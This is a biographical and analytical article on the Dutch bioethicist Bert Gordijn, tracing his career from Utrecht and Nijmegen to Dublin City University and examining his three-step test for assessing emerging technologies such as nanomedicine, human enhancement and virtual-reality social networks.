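# Bert Gordijn: his career and his work on the ethics of emerging technologies

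## Education and career, from Utrecht to Dublin

Bert Gordijn (born 1965) is a Dutch-trained ethicist, and Professor and Director of the Institute of Ethics at Dublin City University (DCU) in Ireland. He works in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, health care and the life sciences. Much of his writing concerns emerging technologies, which are still in research or early use and whose effects are still uncertain. Human cloning and nanotechnology were both at that stage when he began working on them, and in Dublin he also took up digital systems. He edits the journal *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* with the Dutch physician and philosopher Henk ten Have.

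Human enhancement, another recurring term in his work, is the use of technology to improve the traits of healthy people rather than to treat disease. Gordijn's examples were cosmetic surgery and dentistry, performance-enhancing sports medicine and drugs that act on the mind, as DCU News reported in *How can we steer technological developments in a desirable direction?* (2009). Schools and sports clubs also improve healthy people, but this is not usually called enhancement. In *Signalering Ethiek en Gezondheid 2003* (2003), the Dutch Health Council (Gezondheidsraad) explained the difference by the means used. Enhancement draws on genetic, medical and pharmacological knowledge, which can bring about relatively radical and fast changes. Enhancement is therefore distinct from both therapy and ordinary self-improvement. A healthy student who takes a stimulant before an exam is using enhancement,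 while a child who takes the same drug for an attention disorder is receiving treatment, and a student who hires a tutor is pursuing ordinary self-improvement.

### Two doctorates and a quarrel with the word "person"

Gordijn studied philosophy and history in Utrecht, Strasbourg and Freiburg im Breisgau, according to the ADAPT Centre's profile *Bert Gordijn*. He earned a doctorate in philosophy at Freiburg in 1995 and another in bioethics at Nijmegen in 2003.

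The Freiburg dissertation is probably the German book *Person und die Unbestimmbarkeit ihrer Grenzen*, whose subtitle describes it as a fundamental critique of the debate about personal identity. VIAF, which combines the catalogues of many libraries, lists both the book and the Freiburg affiliation under *Gordijn, Bert, 1965-* but does not link the two. Philosophers of personal identity ask what makes someone at seventy the same person as the child of seven, and what changes a person could not survive. The main title translates roughly as "The person and the impossibility of fixing its boundaries", which suggests that Gordijn thought such boundaries could not be settled.

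Four years later, he made a related complaint in medical ethics. Bioethicists often argue about abortion or patients in a coma by asking whether the fetus or patient is a person. In *The troublesome concept of the person*, Gordijn (1999) argued that they should give up the concept because it is superfluous, it is confusing and of little practical use, it leads people to simplify, and it can easily make an argument look more complete than it is. He traced much of the confusion to John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who tied being the same person to having the same consciousness, and identified three ways Locke's ideas influence today's debates.

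Two doctors might disagree, for example, about whether to keep treating a patient in an irreversible coma. One thinks the patient is no longer a person, and the other thinks he still is. They may agree on every medical fact and on what further treatment could achieve. If the first doctor then says "not a person, so we may stop", the word "person" replaces the reasons that should decide the matter, such as the loss of consciousness or the patient's earlier wishes.

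Doctors who drop the word still have to decide which beings have a strong claim to protection, and a substitute like "moral status" or "human dignity" could bring back the same confusion. Gordijn's proposal does not settle that question, but it might force people to name the property they are relying on, which would be of some use on a hospital ward.

The second dissertation is harder to identify. The best candidate is Gordijn's *Medizinische Utopien* (2004), a 258-page book published in Göttingen a year after the Nijmegen doctorate. The timing and subject fit, but there is no direct confirmation. Sarah L. Kirkby translated the book into English as *Medical Utopias* (2006). In it, Gordijn is suspicious, as he was in the 1999 article, and asks whether ethical arguments support the widespread enthusiasm for certain fields of medical research.

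### The Nijmegen department

In these years he worked in the Department of Ethics, Philosophy and History of Medicine at Nijmegen. Ten Have, who headed the department, recalls in the preface to ten Have and Gordijn's *Bioethics in a European Perspective* (2001) that the university formed it in the medical faculty in 1991 by merging three units. Its staff decided to concentrate on health care ethics but keep drawing on philosophy and history, so that students would learn where a moral notion came from as well as how to apply it.

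Teaching was a large part of the department's work. In 1992 it started an annual European Bioethics Seminar, with five days of lectures and small-group case discussions. Around two hundred students from different countries attended over the years. From 2000 the seminar was part of a European Master in Bioethics, a programme of sixteen courses that Nijmegen ran with the universities of Leuven, Padua, Madrid and Basel. The 2001 textbook grew out of the seminar's reading materials. Gordijn wrote two of its case discussions, one on compulsory medical treatment and one on abortion.

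Ten Have's introduction to the book gives a good account of how the department understood bioethics. The older "medical ethics" was the profession's own set of rules, including its etiquette, which doctors accepted when they entered the profession. Ten Have gives two causes for its decline. New techniques, many of which reached the major medical journals only after 1960, raised doubts about the usual goals of medicine. Meanwhile, people's values became more diverse, and a secular view that stressed each patient's right to decide gained ground. These changes led to a new kind of expert, the bioethicist, as well as to public debate and ethics committees where doctors sat with other professionals and sometimes lay people.

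Ten Have also disagreed with the historian Albert Jonsen, who in 1998 called bioethics a quintessentially American phenomenon. He thought its roots lay in Western culture generally, though he granted that the dominant version came from North America. He therefore asked what a European version would look like, and mentioned solidarity and social justice among the values people had proposed as European. He also asked very practical questions, such as whether Dutch patients have a prior right to an organ from a Dutch donor, and whether researchers should be free to experiment on embryos in one country when the law forbids it across the border.

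In their 2001 list of contributors, ten Have and Gordijn describe Gordijn as a "Philosopher and Clinical Ethicist". A clinical ethicist helps hospital staff think through decisions about particular patients. The theological library catalogue IxTheo mistakenly lists him as a physician in its entry *Gordijn, Bert 1965-*. The 2001 list gives that label to ten Have and their colleague Wim Dekkers but not to Gordijn, and both of his doctorates are in philosophical subjects.

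His papers from this period match his job title. One from 2003 compares four methods that hospital staff can use to discuss a hard case, including Socratic dialogue and a method from Nijmegen, and assesses each against the situations in which people use it. A 2001 paper discussed the Dutch government's bill on euthanasia, which parliament approved in an adapted form on 28 November 2000. Under the bill, physicians who ended a patient's life at the patient's request, or helped the patient to do so, would escape punishment if they met certain requirements.

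Gordijn's years in Freiburg helped him publish several of his early papers in German. The publication list in Exaly's *Bert Gordijn* (2024) includes a 1998 article in *Ethik in der Medizin* on the Dutch policy of tolerating euthanasia while it remained a crime, and a 2001 paper on a model of clinical ethics and a training programme for the Malteser hospitals. He seems to have spent a good part of this early period explaining Dutch practice to Germans. VIAF also lists a German book on euthanasia in the Netherlands and another on the limits of medical action in the Netherlands and Germany.

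Two of the German articles already deal with new technology. One, from 1999, is about human cloning, and its title calls this an old debate that is still in its infancy. The other, from 2000, is about umbilical cord blood, which contains stem cells that doctors can transplant. Hospitals and companies in many countries were then setting up banks to store it. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, these transplants raise ethical problems of their own, which must be analysed and resolved before the banks can be justified. This demand came a little late, since some banks already existed. Gordijn went on to make recognisably the same demand of much more speculative research, wanting the ethical analysis done while there was still a decision to take.

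### The move to Dublin

DCU set up its Institute of Ethics in September 2008. No exact date is on record for Gordijn's move to DCU, but an editorial from 2008 still gives his Nijmegen address. By 3 June 2009, when he gave his inaugural lecture on the current and future challenges of ethics, DCU News was calling him the institute's Director. He most likely came to run the institute when it opened or within a few months of that.

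The university asked the institute to create ethical awareness in all of DCU's activities, and to inform the public about ethical issues and encourage debate about them. A brochure of the DCU Institute of Ethics lists its areas of work as government, business, media, science, technology and health care. This is a much wider brief than the one at Nijmegen, where all the work related to medicine. DCU described the institute as the first in Ireland to cover such a broad range of applied ethics.

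It was small, though. The brochure, which dates from before July 2019, names Gordijn, one research fellow (Fiachra O'Brolcháin) and eleven affiliated scholars, most of whom held posts in other parts of DCU, such as nursing, law, theology and business. O'Brolcháin was analysing the ethics of developing, using and distributing assistive technologies for people with autism or intellectual disabilities, as part of a project called ASSISTID.

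ASSISTID is an example of how the institute takes part in funded research. The European Commission, which funds a great deal of research in Europe, expects applicants to address the ethics of their projects and has become stricter about this. The institute offers to handle the ethics as a "work package", a self-contained part of a project with its own tasks, and tells prospective partners that this can make their proposals more competitive.

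That is a rather commercial case for ethics. An ethicist who joins at the proposal stage can influence a design before anyone builds it, but one whose work package depends on the project winning funding is badly placed to argue that the project should not go ahead.

### Visiting, advisory and society posts

University and research-centre profiles of Gordijn mostly repeat one another and rarely date his outside posts. His roles in the International Association for Education in Ethics, a society for people who teach the subject, help to put the profiles in order. He was first its President-Elect and then its President. A notice from the DCU Institute of Ethics, *Bert Gordijn, President of International Association for Education in Ethics, holds keynote*, confirms that he was President when the association met in Porto on 22–24 July 2019, so any profile that calls him President-Elect was written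 before that meeting.

One such profile, *Bert Gordijn*, already lists four visiting posts: Lancaster University in England, Georgetown University in Washington, the National University of Singapore, and the Fondation Brocher, a Swiss foundation that hosts researchers working on the ethical and social side of medicine. The ADAPT Centre profile, from his time as President, adds Yenepoya University in Mangalore, India. New Zealand appears only in the profile that looks most recent, the DCU Institute of Future Media, Democracy and Society's *Professor Bert Gordijn*, which describes his presidency as over.

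Most or all of his advisory work also predates July 2019. He sat on advisory panels and expert committees for the European Chemical Industry Council (a trade association), the European Patent Organisation, the Irish Department of Health and UNESCO. His UNESCO committee appears to have dealt with nanotechnology.

In two of the four cases, he had a colleague with experience inside the organization. The opening pages of *Evaluating New Technologies*, a volume in a book series that he co-edits, list ten Have as director of UNESCO's Division of Ethics of Science and Technology and Alain Pompidou, a former president of the European Patent Office, as one of Gordijn's fellow series editors. It is unclear whether Gordijn knew them before he began the advisory work.

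He has also been a Funded Investigator at ADAPT, an Irish research centre for digital content technology, where his domain is privacy and ethics. The centre's Ethics and Privacy Working Group draws on computer science, law, ethics and sociology, according to the Irish Tech News article *U.S. philosopher Prof Shannon Vallor gives public lecture in TCD*. Gordijn and Declan O'Sullivan, of the computer science school at Trinity College Dublin, jointly supervised Wessel Reijers's doctoral thesis, *Practising Narrative Virtue Ethics of Technology in Research and Innovation* (2019). Reijers submitted it to DCU's School of Computing.

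As of late 2026, Gordijn is still the institute's Director, according to the DCU Institute of Ethics' *Members* page. He also appears to still be Secretary of the European Society for Philosophy of Medicine and Healthcare, as the most recent profile lists him in that office. It is less certain whether he still holds the ADAPT post. The centre's page on him still lists him as President of the ethics teachers' association, so nobody has updated it for some time.

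## Medical utopias and nanotechnology: a three-step test for new research

According to its publisher's description, Gordijn's *Medical Utopias* (2006) starts from the observation that people can long for a life without disease, or for a perfect body, without having any argument for it. It then turns to four fields of research that attract such hopes. Tissue engineers try to grow replacement tissue, often from stem cells. Bioelectronics links the nervous system to computers. Germ-line genome modification changes genes that people pass on to their children. The fourth field is research on slowing or stopping ageing.

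F. Kummer reviewed the German original, *Medizinische Utopien*, for the journal *Imago Hominis* and reported most of its verdicts. Gordijn spent about a third of the book on moral theory, which Kummer found a little long. Gordijn then assessed each field with an early outline of the three-step test. He asked whether the field's aim was achievable, whether it was worth striving for (yes, not clearly, or no), and whether the possible benefit could justify the problems along the way.

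On stem cells, Gordijn gave great weight to protecting the early embryo. He thought that the weak need defending and that anyone unsure of the embryo's moral status should decide in its favour. He cited the Vatican document *Donum vitae* (1987) but did not rely on it, since it would not persuade unbelievers. He supported work on adult stem cells and on turning specialised cells back into unspecialised ones. The most he would accept beyond that was work on embryonic germ cells.

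He judged research on ageing "problematic" and "ethically questionable", partly because only the wealthy could afford a longer life. He rejected the argument that a very long life might turn someone into a different person, which fits his low opinion of arguments about personhood. Kummer gives no overall verdict on bioelectronics. Gordijn welcomed the new therapies it might bring but worried about lasting damage to a patient's personality and autonomy.

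The review describes a chapter on nanomedicine but does not mention germ-line modification. The publisher's chapter list for the English edition does not include nanomedicine, so Gordijn may have replaced one topic with the other. He questioned whether nanomedicine was desirable, because someone would first have to show that the "intelligent" features of tiny computers were safe. A year later he gave a more nuanced answer.

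### Assemblers and grey goo

Most nanotechnologists define their field as the study and making of structures that measure 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or less in at least one dimension. Gordijn (2005) argued in *Nanoethics* that the public debate was largely about a different idea of nanotechnology, which came from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and centred on the self-replicating assembler.

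An assembler would be a computer-controlled molecular machine that put atoms and molecules in place one at a time, so it could build any chemically stable structure it was programmed to build. Drexler combined two older ideas. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how a machine could copy itself from surrounding material, and the physicist Richard Feynman had said in 1959 that the principles of physics did not rule out moving things atom by atom.

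A single assembler would take a very long time to build a car. Drexler proposed that it first copy itself and that the copies do the same. After thirty rounds of doubling, one assembler becomes more than a billion. The operators would then stop the copying and reprogram the assemblers to build the car together.

Gordijn found authors with enormous hopes for nanotechnology. If disease and old age are only bad arrangements of atoms, the reasoning went, medical machines could rearrange them. Some authors expected manufactured food to end hunger, and others expected to copy a human mind into a computer or revive people frozen after death. Some thought healthier bodies and brains would make people more peaceful.

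The worst fear was that a software fault might leave the assemblers copying themselves without stopping. If they could use living things as raw material, they might consume the whole biosphere. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this "grey goo" scenario to public attention in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) is a thriller about escaped nanomachines. Joy also feared that private companies would develop assemblers for profit, which would make the technology hard for governments to control.

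Gordijn thought many on both sides were relying on an outdated picture. Some scientists denied that anyone could build an assembler, but he left that question open and gave more weight to Drexler's own change of mind. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that desktop factories could make useful products without self-replicating machines, which were unnecessary and would be difficult to build. They now worried that people would use such factories to make new weapons. Working scientists, meanwhile, were studying nanotubes, nanoparticles and quantum dots.

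This is a good answer to the fear of grey goo, but a weaker one to some of the other fears Gordijn lists. For example, a dictatorship could use cameras and microphones too small to notice even if no one ever builds an assembler.

### The three steps

Gordijn wanted people to assess particular fields of research, early and in public, before an accident could provoke a backlash. He set three conditions for developing a field further and broke two of them into smaller questions:

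1. The aims must be worth striving for. Which specific field is under assessment, what are its aims, and are those aims valuable?
2. The research must actually help to achieve the aims. Otherwise the money, effort and intelligence go to waste.
3. The ethical problems must be justifiable or surmountable. What are they, and can people deal with them?

If a field fails even one condition, researchers should adapt or halt it. Neither a very valuable aim nor good prospects can make up for the lack of the other.

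The question about the specific field matters because a brain implant for better memory, a water filter and a surveillance device raise quite different problems. Gordijn complained that people made sweeping statements about nanotechnology as a whole. He listed seven fields, from electronics to security, and suspected that even these were too broad.

His main example is nanomedicine, whose aims he divided into two groups. Prevention, diagnosis and therapy pass the first step because they are by and large valuable. They also pass the second, because researchers had already made progress with delivering drugs to the right place in the body, with diagnosis and implants, and with cancer treatment. Enhancement, such as better memory, senses or thinking, looks attractive at first but becomes questionable on closer analysis. It also does badly at the second step, since he knew of no comparable progress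 in the scientific literature. This division explains how nanomedicine as a whole could look questionable in 2004 while much of it passed a year later. The result therefore depends on how finely the assessor divides the field.

Gordijn only illustrated the third step and did not carry it out for nanomedicine. His example was risk management, in which researchers study the nature, size and probability of a field's risks and then look for ways to handle them. He said his subject was method, and the paper contains no final verdict on any field.

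He had three doubts about enhancement as an aim:

- Nobody has clear criteria for which changes to human traits are improvements. A person who forgets nothing, for instance, also keeps every humiliation.
- Enhancement could lead to medicalisation, in which people come to see normal features as defects that need a doctor.
- Health care has limited resources, and it is questionable whether enhancement should have priority.

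The doubt about criteria is the most serious because it concerns the aim itself, but it is probably too strong as a general claim. Most people would call slightly better hearing in old age an improvement without having a theory of improvement. Medicalisation is a side effect and would fit better under the third step. The point about resources is a reason not to pay for enhancement from a public health budget. It is a much weaker reason to stop people buying it themselves, unless doing so takes up doctors' time that sick people need.

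### Who decides which aims are worthwhile?

In a footnote, Gordijn wrote that his method does not presuppose any specific theory of value or ethics. People with different philosophies can therefore use it, but they must each bring their own view of what is valuable. This causes little trouble where nearly everyone agrees, as with relieving pain, but someone who longs to outgrow human limits and someone repelled by the idea will still disagree after working through the first step together.

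Even the benefit of a therapy can be disputed. Cochlear implants allow some deaf people to hear, but members of the deaf community, which has its own language and culture, disputed that this was a benefit. The 2005 paper has no substitute for the long discussion of moral theory that the 2004 book could draw on.

Values also affect the later steps. Gordijn and Cutter (2014), in *In Pursuit of Nanoethics*, introduce a chapter by the philosopher Kevin Elliott on researchers who test whether nanoparticles are toxic. These researchers choose which materials to study, which effects to look for and how much evidence to demand, and each choice can be more or less cautious. So two assessors could read the same toxicology results and disagree about whether a field passes the test.

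In the same introduction, Gordijn and Cutter ask who should make decisions about nanotechnology, and describe three models from the philosopher Joachim Schummer. Governments or large companies can decide in secret. They can inform the public and allow a debate but keep the decision for themselves, or they can give citizens a part in deciding. Gordijn and Cutter observe that scholars increasingly favour the third model, without quite endorsing it themselves. That model would settle whose judgement counts, and it may be the best available answer for a test with no theory of value. It would not guarantee a good judgement, since a majority can also want something worthless.

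### Research with no track record

The second step is easiest for research that is already going well. Gordijn accepted that nobody can predict science in detail, but thought the existing literature often supports a reasoned estimate. But in a young field, a lack of results may only mean that few people have tried.

Gordijn's own history of nanotechnology includes a case that is awkward for the second step of his test. According to Kummer, he recalled in *Medizinische Utopien* that people in the 1960s did not take Feynman's dreams of miniaturisation seriously. An ethicist who applied the second step then would have found no progress in the literature and might have rejected the entire field.

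Treating poor odds as decisive is also a problem. Gordijn thought it pointless to push research that was very unlikely to achieve its aims. But if ten lines of research each had a one-in-ten chance of curing a common form of dementia, a sensible funder might support all ten and expect most to fail, while the test would seem to reject every one.

Gordijn and Cutter later offered a partial reply. They took up a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: people can easily change a technology early on but cannot foresee why they should, and by the time the reasons are clear, change has become slow and expensive. They proposed starting the assessment early and revising it as new facts come in. A failure at the second step would then be provisional. But if researchers stop work after such a failure, they will not produce the new facts that could reverse the judgement. It would make more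 sense to keep the field small and reassess it in a few years.

The third step has the same weakness. By 2014, according to Gordijn and Cutter, worries about grey goo had given way to more realistic ones about nanoparticles. These particles might cross from the blood into the brain, and they react more readily than larger pieces of the same substance because they have more surface for their mass. Little was yet known about these effects, so nobody could say whether the problem could be overcome. Policymakers often turn to the precautionary principle in such cases. Under the version adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Gordijn and Cutter noted that this wording can be interpreted in many ways.

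### The critics of speculative ethics

Two years after Gordijn's paper, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, attacked a habit he saw throughout the ethics of nanotechnology. An author suggests that some technology might be possible (the "if"), then describes a consequence that demands attention now (the "then"), and so treats a remote possibility as inevitable. In one of his examples, some people argue that if ageing could ever be conquered, withholding the means might be like murder, and conclude that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to killing.

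Nordmann thought this gullible and wasteful, because ethicists have limited attention. While philosophers discussed machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already using electrodes deep in the brain to treat tremors and depression, with disturbing effects on patients' moods. He also doubted that people could make sense of improving a human being as a whole. He thought they could only pick out single traits and imagine more of each, like engineers upgrading a product. He wanted ethicists to start from the present and ask how credible a promise is and whether it would solve a problem people actually have.

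Nordmann also showed how a good track record can mislead. Patients who could not move had learned to spell out words on a computer through implanted electrodes. Their speed rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and according to the draft minutes of a workshop, it might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at that rate. Nordmann objected that spelling by concentration and transmitting thoughts are different achievements, so a trend in the first is no evidence for the second. Anyone applying Gordijn's second step would likewise need to check which aim the recorded progress serves.

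Nordmann repeated the charge in *Mind the gap revisited*, a shorter article written with Arie Rip, who studies science and technology policy (Nordmann and Rip, 2009). They counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports on the ethics and social effects of nanotechnology, and thought most of the ethics was too futuristic. They asked for reality checks on promises and for attention to separate nanotechnologies instead of a single "nanotechnology".

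Neither article cites Gordijn, although he had asked for much the same in 2005. He too wanted ethicists to look at specific fields and at what scientists were actually doing, and the second step of his test is a reality check. He and Nordmann also share a doubt about what would count as improving a human being. He therefore has a fairly good reply to the charge of speculation, except that his test considers the value of the aims before the chances of achieving them. As a result, he raised three objections to enhancement before noting that nobody had made any progress towards it. That lack of progress could have been reason enough for an ethicist with limited time to set the subject aside.

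Federica Lucivero reverses this order. In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) took up Nordmann and Rip's warning that ethicists should not take the plausibility of promises for granted. They noticed that people often make bold claims about what a technology will do while assuming that everyone's values won't change. This is also a problem for Gordijn's first step, because an assessor can only judge future aims by present values.

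Lucivero (2016) developed the approach in *Ethical Assessments of Emerging Technologies*, a book in a series that Gordijn co-edits. She argued that expectations about a new technology mix belief with interest. Someone who says that a device will transform medicine may believe it, but may also want funding. An ethicist should therefore examine the device itself, then how people might use it, and then the benefits they expect from it. Lucivero's main case was the Nanopil, a device that patients would swallow to screen for bowel cancer, and she interviewed the scientists developing it. Interviews take much more work than reading the literature, the method Gordijn proposed, but they are better suited to a field with hardly any literature. Gordijn and Cutter mention the 2011 article as an interesting new approach to foreseeing a technology's effects.

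Others have catalogued the arguments that recur whenever a new technology appears. Critics of a promise tend to ask whether it is plausible, whether its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and whether the supposed benefits are really benefits. These questions are close to Gordijn's three steps in a different order, which suggests that he systematized arguments people were already having. Promoters also commonly announce a revolution to attract money, then say the technology is not new when critics object that nobody knows the risks of something so new. Gordijn and Cutter reject as a non sequitur one version of this answer, that artificial nanoparticles must be harmless because natural ones have long existed.

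The ethicists who drew up this catalogue cited Gordijn's 2005 paper only in passing, among examples of general calls for reflection and of writing about utopias and doomsday. They also doubted that people with opposed interests would ever reach a consensus by reasoning, and expected more from open conflict. Gordijn hoped for a "rational and systematic" assessment. Opponents can use his test to find which step they disagree about, but a company that has invested in a field has little reason to accept that the field has failed the test.

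### Convergence and enhancement

Gordijn returned to enhancement in *Converging NBIC Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2006). NBIC convergence is the expected merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Its supporters, who had developed their ideas at a series of American workshops, hoped to use it to improve people's senses, movement, thinking, moods and looks. Gordijn examined their claims that the project was new and that its prospects were extraordinarily good.

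The claim about prospects belongs to the second step of Gordijn's test. Novelty is not part of the test, but it matters in practice because promoters use it to win attention. Gordijn and Cutter, who cite the 2006 paper on this point, still considered it an open question what was converging. It might be the research communities, their vocabularies or their main theories. Until someone answers that question, it is hard to say whether the convergence is new. Gordijn and Cutter add that novelty depends on how closely one looks. For example, threats to privacy are ancient, but a particular sensor may threaten privacy in a new way.

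Gordijn also wrote a chapter on NBIC convergence for *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* (2008), a volume he co-edited. Other contributors covered ageing, germ-line modification and bioelectronics, three of the four fields in *Medical Utopias*. Walter Glannon, whose argument about identity in a very long life Gordijn had rejected in 2004, wrote the chapter on ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why he wants to become posthuman, and Charles Rubin then asks what the good of transhumanism is.

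*In Pursuit of Nanoethics* is a broader collection, with chapters on biodiversity, risk and public opinion as well as medicine. Søren Holm asks whether nanotechnology needs its own branch of ethics, and distinguishes four meanings of the question, from a need for a new ethical theory to a need for experts. Robert Simpson and Robert Sparrow argue that if nanotechnology made soldiers almost invulnerable to poorer enemies, unjust wars would become more likely.

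## Steering technology early: the Dublin work on digital systems

Gordijn's inaugural lecture of June 2009, "Ethics: current and future challenges", concentrated on two challenges. The first was that religious organisations, corporations, health care organisations and the media had not become responsible or open enough to match their power. The second was that technology was growing so fast that people had new powers to change both the material world and themselves. DCU News reported that he wanted ethicists to look ahead and help steer technology in desirable directions. This is anticipatory ethics, the ethical assessment of a technology before people use it widely, while they can still change its course.

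He told his audience that thirty years earlier people had thought of mobile phones, email and the web as science fiction. This was not quite accurate, since some researchers were already sending email in the 1970s, but that early use supports his case. If the technologies that will matter in thirty years already exist in some laboratory, an ethicist who reads the technical literature has a fair chance of noticing them.

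One of his two examples was geo-engineering, or intervening in the environment on a global scale. He expected it to attract more interest if politicians failed to cut carbon dioxide emissions. But it might have terrible side effects, lead to conflicts over control and liability, or be used as a weapon of mass destruction. By his own three-step test, geo-engineering is too broad a category. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could change the weather in other countries, so a conflict over control is easy to imagine. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air work slowly and would make a poor weapon.

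His other example was human enhancement, where he added a worry to the three doubts in his 2005 paper. People who rely on technological fixes might neglect older ways of improving themselves, such as exercise and study. This is a prediction about behaviour, and the effect could differ from case to case. Someone who has surgery for a flatter stomach may stop exercising, but a student who takes a stimulant to revise for longer is studying more.

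### The turn to digital technology

Neither example was digital, but Gordijn's papers in DCU's research repository show a shift towards digital subjects from 2013. The shift was gradual, because several of the new subjects still concerned health. Tim Jacquemard was the lead author of a 2013 review on lifelogs, the digital records people make of their own lives with cameras and sensors. Peter Novitzky led a 2014 review on ambient assisted living, which uses devices in the home to support people with dementia. In 2022, Michał Wieczorek led a review on self-tracking, and Mohammad Hosseini led one on social science research with big data.

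Gordijn is not the lead author of any of these papers and is usually listed last, a position that often goes to the senior researcher. In 2024 he returned to the subject of climate with a review of the ethics of carbon pricing, written with Jeanne Magnetti, the lead author, and Goran Dominioni. Carbon pricing makes polluters pay for their emissions, so it is one of the political measures he had feared in 2009 would fail.

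### A social network in virtual reality

In *The Convergence of Virtual Reality and Social Networks* (2014), O'Brolcháin, Jacquemard and four colleagues, with Gordijn as last author, imagined a social network that offered immersive virtual worlds and had a large part of the world's population as members. Members would appear as avatars that looked like them and copied their movements and expressions in real time. They would meet friends there and consult doctors, teachers and accountants, some of whom would be software. The authors thought this plausible because online games were becoming more social and Facebook had just bought the virtual-reality company Oculus for $2 billion.

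They distinguished seven threats to privacy and twelve to autonomy, or self-government, and sorted them into six groups:

| Under threat | What people could lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational privacy | Control over facts about themselves | The retailer Target worked out from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for baby clothes |
| Physical privacy | Shelter from observation | Eye-tracking devices record how long users look at a product and how they react |
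| Associational privacy | Control over who takes part in an event | Thousands of people turn up to a party that a teenager announced on Facebook |
| Knowledge | The facts they need to make a choice | A software avatar smiles at one political idea and frowns at another |
| Freedom | Room to act as they choose | Users who feel constantly watched start to censor themselves |
| Authenticity | A life according to their own will | People let apps dictate how they eat, cook and exercise |

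The arguments about privacy depend on those about autonomy more than this layout suggests. The authors drew on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that people violate privacy when they break the norms for sharing information in a particular context. For example, patients expect their doctor, but not their employer, to know their medical history. The authors also expected the new networks to create new norms, under which people might have almost no privacy left. Nobody would then be breaking the norms, so Nissenbaum's theory alone would give people little to object to. Autonomy gives them a stronger objection, because they need somewhere private to try out ideas and make mistakes in order to think for themselves.

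For remedies, the authors rejected both abandoning the technology and adopting it whatever the cost, and chose an "Aristotelian" middle way. Almost any policy lies between those two extremes, so this label does not help much, but the proposals themselves are specific:

- Policymakers should limit the data that companies and government agencies can collect, make sure users can tell when a camera is on, check that contracts are fair and put the subject on the school curriculum.
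- Providers should encrypt people's data, let them see and delete it, and personalise information less.
- Users should read contracts carefully, block cameras and trackers, and pay for services that protect them.

The authors admitted that less personalisation would conflict with the companies' economic interests, which makes it unlikely without a law. They also suggested that governments might fund free alternatives to Google and Facebook. That proposal is hard to reconcile with their warning that governments could use data from such networks to find and arrest opponents. They asked for democratic oversight, but it is weakest in the countries where governments are most likely to use the data this way.

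As of late 2026, the scenario has not come about. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and invested heavily in virtual worlds, but most people still use social networks on an ordinary screen. O'Brolcháin and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that users might be content to post holiday photos. The software avatars they described have arrived in a way, as chatbots that people consult for advice or company without entering a virtual world.

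Nordmann's complaint about "if and then" reasoning applies to the paper but weakens it only to a limited extent. The authors said that the problems were not entirely new and that virtual reality would make them worse. Many of their examples, like Target's coupons, had already happened on the ordinary internet or in shops, so they don't depend on the forecast.

Their funding came from REVERIE, a European Union project that was itself trying to build a space where real and virtual worlds interact. This is relevant to their conclusion that the development of the technology need not necessarily stop.

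### Thirty-five ways of practising ethics

Wessel Reijers, whose doctoral thesis Gordijn co-supervised, led a review of proposed methods for bringing ethics into research and innovation. PhilArchive lists seven authors for *Methods for Practising Ethics in Research and Innovation* (2018), with Reijers first and Gordijn last. In October 2015 they ran ten searches in each of three databases, looking only for work in English, and got 2,626 hits. After reading titles and abstracts and removing duplicates, they had 73 sources. They found 63 more in the reference lists of those sources and counted 35 methods in the combined 136.

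The authors sorted the methods by when people use them: before a technology takes shape ("ex ante"), during design and testing ("intra"), or once it exists ("ex post"). A camera that detects falls in the home of someone with dementia can illustrate one method of each kind.

Philip Brey, who co-wrote the review, devised anticipatory technology ethics, a method for assessing a technology before it is developed. Assessors examine the technology at three levels and compare each with a list of values. At the level of the technology, software that recognises human bodies makes surveillance easier in general. At the level of the artefact, a camera that sends video to a server creates a risk of leaks. At the level of the application, a resident with dementia may be unable to consent. The assessors then judge how important and how likely each problem is.

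Value sensitive design is used during development and has three parts. The designers first identify the values and people involved, such as the resident's safety and privacy and the interests of family and nurses. They then study what these people think, for instance through interviews. Finally, they examine how technical choices help or harm the values. They might decide that the camera should analyse images itself and send out only an alarm.

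The ethical matrix is used after development. It is a table with principles along one side and the affected groups along the other. In the cell for the resident's autonomy, assessors might write that the camera lets the resident stay at home longer but also watches every meal. In the cell for the nurses' well-being, they might write that it saves them night visits.

The matrix sets out the conflict between safety and privacy clearly but does not help resolve it. This was one of the review's main criticisms of methods for existing technologies. The authors recommended that any method with several values include a justified ranking or a procedure for balancing them. Gordijn's own 2005 test does not meet this standard, because he deliberately left the choice of values to the user.

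The review took Nordmann's objection to speculation seriously when discussing the early methods, and said that their users should discuss the limits of what anyone can know about the future. Where foresight fails, it recommended studying the promises people are making now, as Lucivero does, or cultivating researchers' character so that they cope better with surprises. It is hard to see how a funding body would check whether researchers' character was being cultivated.

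They thought the design methods gave engineers and scientists too little help in doing ethics themselves, and lacked a good theory of how a machine comes to embody a value. People may not use a machine as its designers intended. Methods of all three kinds were vague about whom to consult, and some gave participants a preset list of values. They also warned that consultation cannot replace moral judgement. A survey might show that most families want the camera, but that alone would not make it right to install one.

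Few of these methods had become standard practice. Health technology was the best-represented field, but even there none seemed to be in wide use as of 2015. Dividing the methods by stage is still a sensible way to choose between them, though some fit more than one stage. Ursin, Müller and colleagues (2024) later surveyed journals for ethics methods that do not involve collecting data, in *Non-empirical methods for ethics research on digital technologies in medicine, health care*.

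### The Ethics Canvas and cybersecurity

Reijers based two chapters of the 2019 thesis on the review, then tried to address the review's criticisms with a new method. The thesis combines virtue ethics, which asks what character people should develop, with the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's theory of narrative. Reijers argued that technologies, rather like stories, shape how people experience and understand the social world. In the method's three phases, people analyse a technical practice, evaluate it and recommend changes, such as an ethical oath for researchers or more democratic decisions.

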